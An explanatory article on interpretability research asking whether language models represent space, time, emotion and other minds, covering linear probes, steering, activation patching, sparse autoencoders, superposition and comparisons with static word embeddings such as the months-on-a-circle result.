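# How language models represent space, causation, other minds and emotion, and whether this amounts to meaning

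## What it would mean for a language model to represent more than word patterns

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. This stage rewards only accurate predictions of text. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, for example on people's ratings of its answers.

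Researchers have nonetheless found quantities inside trained models that appear to correspond to facts about something other than text, such as the location of a city, the mistaken belief of a character in a story, or the emotion in a passage. Whether these findings show that a model represents the world, or only that it has learned word patterns very thoroughly, depends partly on experiments and partly on what "represent" means. People who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about what the word means.

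### One sentence on its way through a model

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The first step is to split this text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this text becomes five tokens. A rarer name such as Ouagadougou is split into several.

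For each token the model looks up a list of numbers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write out what happens next for a small model with 512 numbers per token. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why so much of this field sounds like geometry. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, eight in this model, and each layer does two additions:

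$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Here $x$ is the token's current list of numbers, $h$ indexes the layer's attention heads, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At "is", a head computes a weight for each token so far, takes a compressed copy of each token's numbers, mixes the copies according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the numbers at "is". Those numbers initially contain no information about France, but a head that puts a large weight on "France" adds some.

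Both operations add to $x$ rather than replace it, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer from the bottom of the model to the top reads from and adds to. The Bau Lab, which studies the insides of neural networks, credits the idea in its course notes to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A layer doesn't have to read or change the whole list. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write a feature into a small part of the space, which serves as a kind of private channel, and later layers read it from there.

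After the last layer, the model converts its numbers for "is" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should be among the most probable tokens. To write a longer text, the program appends a token and runs the model again.

Training constrains only the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out. Nobody specifies what the numbers in between should stand for. If they have an orderly relation to cities or feelings, training produced that relation, either because it helped prediction or as a by-product of something that did.

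### Concepts as directions, and sometimes as circles

The main working idea about activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formulation. A feature is some property of the input, such as "this is in French". Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$ and a value $x_i$ that measures how strongly it is present, and the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. A later layer can then compute how French a passage is just by measuring how far the activation extends along the French direction.

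Word embeddings, which predate today's language models, give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from which words occur near each other. In a classic example, the list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" lands close to "queen" in some embeddings, as though "male to female" were a direction. The effect is less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on early analogy tests but below 30% on a larger one. Because these embeddings learn only from which words occur together, finding a direction inside a language model does not by itself show that the model represents more than word patterns.

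Frequency may matter inside full language models too. The survey describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which the relation between a country and its capital had a linear form but the relation between a company and its chief executive did not. Countries appear in text with their capitals far more often than companies appear with their chief executives.

The survey separates a strong version of the idea, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false as it stands. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and so do the twelve months. A circle needs two dimensions, and it does not split into two separate features the way a position on a map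 might split into latitude and longitude. Other work has found numbers on a spiral. The weak version gains support from each new example but is hard to refute, because finding features that are not directions does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about directions has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, feature and set of test inputs.

Shapes like the weekday circle can also be over-interpreted. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whether the arc between two days represents the time between them, such as Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. It found that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that researchers had added the curve joining them. Clock times moved the activation for a day towards its neighbours by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44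 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, and ordinary web text produced no activations in the arcs between days.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more than 512 features. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

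*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which a single number represents two features. Suppose the features are "is in French" and "mentions a dog", each either present or absent, and independent of each other. The number is the sum of +1 if the text is in French and −1 if it mentions a dog. A decoder that reads any positive number as French and any negative number as a dog is wrong only when both features are present, because the sum is then 0 and it reports neither. If each feature appears in one text in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variation in each. This works because the features are rare. A linear decoder, which can only scale and shift the number, recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

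That last figure matters for what follows because the most common tool for finding representations is linear. If a linear readout fails to find a feature, the model may still represent it in a form that the readout cannot separate from neighbouring features.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if both storage and readout are linear. But Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in tiny networks trained on artificial data, whose features they had put in themselves, and they warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

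### What the two sides disagree about

In the simplest version of the dispute, one side holds that a model trained on text can learn only the statistics of word use, because its training data contains only words. The other side holds that predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes. Consider a story that reads "They left Lyon for Paris at dawn, with the sun coming in through the window on the". The next word depends on Paris being north of Lyon, on the sun rising in the east, and on east being to the right of someone travelling north. Hardly any text states all of this. A model that consistently gets such cases right, with new cities and new times of day, seems to have something inside it that functions like a map.

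Describing how a language model is trained can't settle, for either side, whether it represents more than word patterns. People often answer that a model "only predicts the next token" or only multiplies matrices, which Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy. This is a true description of the task, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that carries out the task. Similarly, knowing that a human chess player only moves pieces doesn't tell us what goes on in the player's head.

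The two positions can both be true, because the first is about where a model's contents come from and the second is about what those contents are. Word statistics partly reflect how the world is; for instance, "Paris" often appears near "Seine" because the river runs through the city. A learner that receives only the statistics could therefore develop a world model, meaning an internal representation whose parts and relations match those of some environment and that the learner uses to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It was never given the board or the rules, but representing the board was a compact way to predict the lists, and the researchers could read the positions of the discs from the model's activations.

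But the same reasoning also gives the sceptic a reply. If the world shapes word statistics, then a structure in a model that looks like a map may reflect only those statistics. Gupta and colleagues point to recent work showing that regularities in the data can by themselves produce the kinds of geometric structure found in models. A ring of weekdays in a model is therefore not evidence that the model grasps time. It is therefore useful to compare a model with a much simpler learner that has only counts of which words occur together. Only structure that the simpler learner can't reproduce could support the view that the model represents more than word patterns.

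### Three questions

Whether a language model contains a piece of information, whether it uses that information, and whether the information is about the world are three separate questions. Much of the confusion in this area comes from answering one of them and claiming to have answered another.

Presence is the easiest to show. A researcher trains a small separate program, a probe, to predict a property such as latitude from the model's activations, and checks whether it succeeds on new examples. Success establishes little, as Millière and Buckner illustrate with an analogy. If wooden letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, somebody with the right instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

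To show that a model uses a representation, researchers must change the activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The months of the year show why this test is necessary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does this even though its representations of the months lie on a circle, which would seem to let it start at August and go halfway round. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model printed 14, or sometimes 114. Such copying produced the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

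Engels and colleagues had earlier intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models do compute with the circles. Both results may be right, because the models could use the circle to represent the input and output months but do the addition with ordinary numbers. All of these experiments used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a larger model might do the arithmetic differently.

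The third question differs in kind, and no intervention can settle it alone, because a feature can be present and in use but still be only about sentences. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale, from "some decoder can extract it" to "the account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to". A purely grammatical feature could reach the top step. Millière and Buckner describe experiments on a grammatical feature in BERT, an older language model. Ravfogel and colleagues altered the model's information about whether a word sits inside a relative clause, to see how its choice between singular and plural verbs would respond.

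Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for a state to represent a thing: it carries information about the thing, it affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can be wrong. The first two match the first two questions. The third is harder to apply, because whether a state is wrong depends on what it is about. Suppose a model's internal latitude for Timbuktu is off by ten degrees. The state is mistaken if it is about the city, but it could be accurate if it is about how people write the word "Timbuktu", because people write misleading things about Timbuktu. The activation and the output are the same on both readings, so choosing between them requires an account of what ties an internal state to one particular thing in the world. Philosophers call this referential grounding, and the available theories disagree.

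Space, causation, other minds and emotion are good topics for studying all three questions because each lets us check a model against something besides the text: measured distances, the results of an action, what a character has and has not seen, or people's own ratings of how they feel. They also differ in how much can be inferred from word counts alone, since neighbouring cities often appear in the same sentence, while a character's false belief may depend on a single event in a new story.

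## How internal representations are found and tested

Most searches for a representation start with a list of labelled examples. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They tested how well a simple formula could predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activation.

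### Reading a property from activations

The formula is a linear probe. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$, with one row per place, and put the true coordinates in a matrix $Y$. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights $W$ that minimize the sum of two terms:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Llama-2 models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per activation, and the probe needs a weight for each one, so without the penalty it could easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Fitting the probe does not change the language model's parameters. To predict the location of a new place, the researcher multiplies its activation by $\hat W$.

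The usual score for a numerical property is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that guesses the average latitude for every place scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new places. For the largest Llama-2 model, the linear probe scored 0.911 on places it was not trained on. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, scored 0.926, so a linear formula recovered the coordinates almost as well.

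For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is happy rather than sad, the probe gives each sentence a score, and researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen happy sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen sad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on which score is used as the cutoff between happy and sad.

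A difference-of-means direction is simpler. The researcher averages the activations on happy sentences, averages those on sad sentences, and subtracts:

$$d = \mu_{\text{happy}} - \mu_{\text{sad}}, \qquad \hat w = d / \|d\|$$

The second step scales the direction to length 1. A probe can give a different direction for the same data, because it uses any number in the activation that improves its predictions. Suppose one number depends on both mood and sentence length, and another depends only on length. A good probe subtracts some of the second from the first, even though the second contains no information about mood by itself. This improves the probe's predictions of mood but makes its direction worse for steering, because pushing the activation along it also changes the number for length.

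Both methods need somebody to choose a concept and label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders do without labels. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain in their survey of these methods, a sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list $a$, consisting mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

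$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, which combines the rebuilding error with a penalty on the total size of the entries in $a$. The list $a$ is usually 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, so an activation of 4,096 numbers gets at least 65,536 candidate features. Giving each feature its own direction is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, for instance from the texts that activate it. Many features never activate, and broad, common ones can crowd out specific ones. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, and small errors can accumulate as later layers process it.

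### A happy direction in two dimensions

In this hypothetical example, a model has only two numbers per activation, and all the values are invented. The first number tracks mood and the second tracks exclamation marks, but the researcher doesn't know this.

| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| They won the cup! | happy | (5, 4) |
| She got the job. | happy | (5, 1) |
| The dog died! | sad | (1, 4) |
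| He failed the exam. | sad | (1, 1) |

The happy average is (5, 2.5) and the sad average is (1, 2.5). The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives $\hat w = (1, 0)$. Multiplying a sentence's activation by $\hat w$ number by number and adding the results gives the sentence's score. The midpoint between the two averages, (3, 2.5), scores 3, which is a natural cutoff. A new sentence, "The train was on time.", has the activation (4, 1) and scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4, which is above the cutoff and therefore on the happy side.

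Steering uses the same direction to change the activation while the model runs:

$$a' = a + \alpha\hat w$$

With a strength $\alpha$ of −3, the sentence about the punctual train moves from (4, 1) to (1, 1), the same point as "He failed the exam." If later layers use the first number, the model should now continue the text as though the train's punctuality were bad news.

Suppose the researcher had collected only sentences like the first and the last, so that every happy sentence ended in an exclamation mark and no sad one did. The difference of means becomes (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6), a direction tilted 37 degrees away from mood and towards punctuation. The cutoff, at the midpoint, is now 3.9. The sentence about the punctual train scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 and is classified as sad, while "We missed the last train!", with an activation of (2, 4),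 scores 4.0 and is classified as happy. No other cutoff would classify both correctly, because the sad sentence scores higher than the happy one.

The tilted direction nevertheless looks better than the correct one on its training data, because it separates the two groups by 5 units, compared with 4 for the correct direction. It would also seem to pass a steering test. Adding five units of it to the activation for "He failed the exam." moves that activation to (5, 4), and the model's text would become happier and contain many exclamation marks.

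### Ruling out the probe and the words

Testing the tilted direction on new sentences from the same source would not expose the mistake, because they would have the same punctuation problem. Researchers therefore use several controls, each of which checks for a different way a direction could score well for the wrong reason.

One such reason is that the probe may have memorized words. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, describes selectivity, a measure that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They trained the same probe a second time after giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The control works best when the same words appear in both the training and the test data. If the test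 data contain only names that were absent from training, no probe can predict their random labels, and the control mainly detects errors such as duplicate entries.

A probe can also supply structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen with their map. If the model stored only which country each place is in, as a separate yes-or-no feature for every country, a probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would place new Norwegian towns near the middle of Norway, and $R^2$ would be high, even though the latitudes came from the probe.

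Holding out random places does not detect this, so Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole countries. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an average error of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe was trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it was not. The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout, and conceded that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could still explain the result.

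To measure how much the words alone reveal, which neither control does, researchers train the same kind of probe on static word embeddings of the same names or sentences. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the comparison more precise by giving a probe both the baseline and the activation and counting only the improvement over the baseline. The comparison is essential for geography because even simple co-occurrence methods recover the rough relative positions of cities. A probe on a network with random parameters is another useful baseline because it shows how much was readable before the model learned anything.

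### Changing the activation

A probe that survives every control still shows only that the information is there. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes and interventions as strong evidence. The logic of an intervention is the same whichever part of the model the researcher changes:

$$\Delta F = F(\text{changed run}) - F(\text{normal run})$$

$F$ is a measurable output, such as the probability of the word "Paris", and everything else in the run stays the same until the change takes effect.

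If steering along a direction has much more effect than random pushes of the same length, then later layers respond to that direction, though the model may not rely on it without steering. A large enough $\alpha$ can produce an activation unlike any that real text produces, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it normally works. A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the model may store the property as something other than a single direction, such as the circle that represents weekdays.

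Projecting out tests whether the model needs the direction, by removing the activation's component along it:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

If the output gets worse, something along that direction mattered, but because of superposition it could be a neighbouring feature that overlaps with the intended one. If the output doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Zero is also not always a neutral value. In the invented example, projecting out mood moves the punctual train from (4, 1) to (0, 1), which is sadder than any of the sad sentences. Setting the first number to its average of 3 would be a fairer way to remove mood, and researchers often substitute an average for this reason.

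Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on another input, which avoids made-up values. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known version by Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how models recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable. They then reran the noisy version many times, restoring one activation from the normal run each time, and measured how much of the probability came back. The activations that mattered most were those of the early-layer MLPs at the tokens of the name and the later-layer attention heads at the final token. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact at the name and later moves it to the final token, where it makes the prediction.

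Patching shows that an activation contains something sufficient to change the answer. But it copies the whole activation, including its information about grammar, topic and position, so the conclusion depends on how closely the two inputs match. For example, "The Space Needle is in" and "the Eiffel Tower, in" differ in wording as well as in city, so the patch transfers both differences. A narrower version copies only the component along a chosen direction, which tests that direction with values that occur in real text. Patching also needs a separate run of the model for every site, so a full search of a large model takes a lot of compute.

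### Two cases of readable but inert

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that a model's activations track its own uncertainty, but that changing those activations hardly affects how uncertain the model is. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability that the next token is $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one token and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two.

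The researchers grouped the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the prediction the model was about to make, then averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, so entropy was easy to read from the activations. They then pushed activations in layers 4 to 20 towards each of 20 averages and measured the entropy of the output. If the model used this representation to set its uncertainty, output entropy should rise with target entropy at a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.011 on chat text and 0.035 on web text. Moving the target across its full range, from 0 to 0.93, changed output entropy by only 0.04 on chat text and 0.06 on web text.

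The model also tracks how surprising the latest token was, given its own previous prediction. Steering towards higher surprise did raise the output entropy, by roughly as much as the target changed. The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, because the surprise experiment steered layers 0 to 39, while the entropy experiment stopped at layer 20 of 80, leaving 60 layers in which the model could recompute its uncertainty from other information. Still, the simplest reading is that the entropy signal accurately tracks the model's uncertainty but does not control it.

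In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) claims more broadly that representations become readable before they become causal. The study tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at eight points in training and on four families of short tasks. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, a probe could read the target property almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own answers lagged far behind; in the largest model, their AUC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training.

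Xun then steered the models along each probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random directions' effects. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way. In the fifth, it moved the answer the right way, but the effect had vanished by the next saved copy of the model.

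The title claims more than the results show. At the end of training no model size had a significant steering effect, so the study did not observe these representations becoming causal at all. Its design also makes the failures hard to interpret:

- All four task families rest on contrasts between answer formats. A near-perfect probe at step 1,000 may be reading a cue in the prompt, and the study has no untrained model for comparison.
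- The standard push had a length of 1 throughout, while the usual size of the largest model's activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. The same push was therefore about 26 times the normal size early in training and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports flat results at other strengths but does not list them.
- In the two largest models, the measurement noise exceeded the biggest effect found anywhere in the study.

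A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, produced a similar result, but it counted as weak under Xun's own rules. The study gives clear reason not to assume that a direction good for reading is also good for steering, but little support for a general law about the order in which the two develop.

### When a state counts as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. These criteria closely match Millière and Buckner's three conditions, but Harding aims to make each one testable with probes and interventions. She describes them as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they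 are strictly necessary and sufficient.

The entropy signal meets the first criterion and, in the experiment so far, fails the second. The surprise signal meets both.

The third criterion is separate because "information" can be defined so that it is never wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. On that definition, representation would need something more than information. Probes measure a weaker, statistical relation, in which the activation reduces uncertainty about the property on average. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.911 can therefore still badly misplace an occasional city.

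Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the misrepresentation criterion and sets stricter conditions on use. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. These conditions exclude many correlations that the system doesn't use. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to a driver, because nothing the driver does depends on that information. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city.

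Yetman objects to the third criterion because errors in a representation don't always coincide with failures in using it. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. The examples are convincing about what explains success and failure, but they don't count against the criterion as Harding states it, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets that requirement because it shows the side streets incorrectly.

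When a probe gives a false reading, either the model has misrepresented the input or the researcher has picked out the wrong direction. Harding's account suggests a way to tell which, because it counts a representation as incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. In the invented example, the tilted direction scored "We missed the last train!" as happy. If the model goes on to write about a celebration, it has misrepresented the sentence, but if it writes about a cold night on the platform, it represented the mood correctly and the researcher's direction was wrong.

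## What word co-occurrence alone can reproduce

Static word embeddings give each word a single list of numbers, or vector, regardless of context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Researchers usually represent a place name, a sentence or a whole story by averaging the vectors of its words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Static embeddings are a useful baseline for probes on language models because they are so crude, with no layers or attention heads to process the text.

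### How location gets into word counts

The counts in this table are invented. They record how often three city names appear within a few words of "olive", "snow" and "airport".

| | olive | snow | airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 (0.22) | 4 (−0.41) | 6 (0) |
| Seville | 12 (0.41) | 2 (−1.10) | 6 (0) |
| Oslo | 2 (−1.39) | 12 (0.69) | 6 (0) |

The numbers in brackets are pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares each count with what chance would produce:

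$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the pair's share of all the counts, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the shares of each word. Lisbon has a third of the 60 counts and "olive" has two fifths, so we would expect 8 pairs by chance. The table has 10, so the score is log(10/8), or 0.22. "Airport" scores 0 with every city because it makes up the same share of each city's counts.

Each row of PMI values is a crude embedding. The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. It is 0.99 for Lisbon and Seville and −0.82 for Lisbon and Oslo, and these values can arise even if no sentence in the text mentions two of these cities or gives a latitude. A straight line from the "snow" column to latitude, fitted using only Seville (37 degrees north) and Oslo (60 degrees), puts Lisbon at 46 degrees.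 That is seven degrees too far north, but fairly close for a probe fitted to two cities and one word.

Real embeddings use many more words and then compress the table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, which gives a table $M$ with 625 million entries. (They used a close approximation to PMI that stays between −2 and 2.) They split the table into independent patterns and kept the $d$ strongest:

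$$M = \Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top, \qquad w_i = \left(\Phi_{i1}\sqrt{|\Lambda_1|},\ \dots,\ \Phi_{id}\sqrt{|\Lambda_d|}\right)$$

Each column of $\Phi$ is one pattern across the vocabulary, $\Lambda$ gives the strength of each pattern, and $w_i$ is the final vector for word $i$. Word2Vec, probably the best-known embedding method, goes through the text without building the table and makes the vectors of words that occur together more similar. Karkada and colleagues showed in earlier work that this approximates the same calculation.

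Researchers knew long before large language models existed that such methods could recover maps. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied 50 large US cities in samples of three newspapers, each a few million words long. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph, compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word, and compared every pair of cities. A standard scaling procedure then placed the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. The two-dimensional correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Newspaper reports often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the effect. They therefore also counted how often city names fell within five words of each other in a corpus of a trillion words, which gave a correlation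 of 0.32.

These maps were rough. Similarities between cities imply distances but not directions, so a map and its mirror image fit the data equally well. Probes avoid this problem because the researcher supplies the true coordinates of the training cities. Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet of paper. The students' average positions scored 0.56 on the two-dimensional measure, barely above the *Wall Street Journal* map, although they scored much higher than it on latitude alone (0.83 against 0.32) and longitude alone (0.81 against 0.61).

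In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) tested what these methods learn from text by inventing maps of 20 cities and generating 10,000 statements about each map, such as "A is north of B" or "A is far from B". When statements about nearby cities were more frequent, four standard methods, including GloVe and a version of Word2Vec, recovered the map to a statistically significant degree in 23 of 24 tests. When every pair of cities appeared equally often, they did so in only 2 of 24. The statements still described the layout, but the methods depended on how often two cities appeared together and made little use of the spatial relations the statements described.

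A fifth method, also trained only on the statements, recovered every map in both conditions, with correlations of at least 0.83. It stored each statement separately and compared two cities by how each related to a third. So a learner with access only to text can get more out of it than static embeddings do.

### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues found that the months lie on a circle in plain word embeddings, as they do inside language models, and worked out why. The circles of months and weekdays in language models had looked like a sign of something beyond word counts.

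Their explanation starts from a symmetry in the text. How often two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April co-occur about as strongly as September and October, after allowing for how common each word is. Formally:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

In the part of the table that covers the months, each row is therefore the row above it moved along by one place. Any table with this property splits into waves, whatever the exact values of $C$. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year, is the strongest. The vector for month number $m$ is then, up to a constant:

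$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \dots\right), \qquad a_1 > a_2 > \dots$$

The first two numbers place each month on a circle, 30 degrees past the previous month. The later, smaller numbers bend the circle into a shape like the edge of a saddle.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their statistics differ from those of other years. For US states, the strongest patterns change slowly across the map, so neighbouring states get similar values. A few of these slow waves added together approximate a straight gradient from south to north or west to east fairly well. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can use this to read a state's position,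 and that its error shrinks as the embedding includes more waves. We should therefore expect any learner that compresses these statistics to form a map that a linear probe can read.

They then removed the counts that the explanation seemed to need by setting every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings computed from the altered table, and the similarities between the new vectors came close to reproducing the deleted entries.

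The circle survived because the rest of the vocabulary also has seasons. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word $i$ a favourite time of year $t_i$:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the current time of year and $g$ peaks when $t$ matches the word's own season. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two words depends only on the gap between their seasons, so the symmetry follows from the model. The 144 month–month entries contribute little compared with all the others. The circle reappeared even when the vocabulary contained only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, still without month–month counts. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months showed no clear order.

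The proofs cover only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, so it is plausible but not proven that its circles have the same origin. The static vector for "May" sits off the circle because "may" is also a verb, and that vector can't change with context. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma's activations start out similarly distorted but move onto the circle as they pass through the layers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also points to structure that static vectors lack. It compared how different systems arrange the same concepts and found that the arrangements in language models reading words in context are more similar to each other than to those in Word2Vec or GloVe, at every layer.

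### Places and dates without a language model

When Gurnee and Tegmark published their map from Llama-2, a commentary titled *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* called it not very surprising, since Word2Vec could already complete "Paris − France + Italy" with "Rome". But completing that analogy does not show that Word2Vec can predict a city's latitude. In the closest earlier comparison, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study covered only small models and a few hundred cities, but they did not test static embeddings such as Word2Vec on their own data.

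In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published analyses, of place, time, pain and emotion, using static vectors instead of a language model's activations. He kept the original type of probe and scoring method. For place and time, he used Gurnee and Tegmark's own place names and their list of 37,539 historical figures, with the same division into training and test items. He also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B to score everything on the same names.

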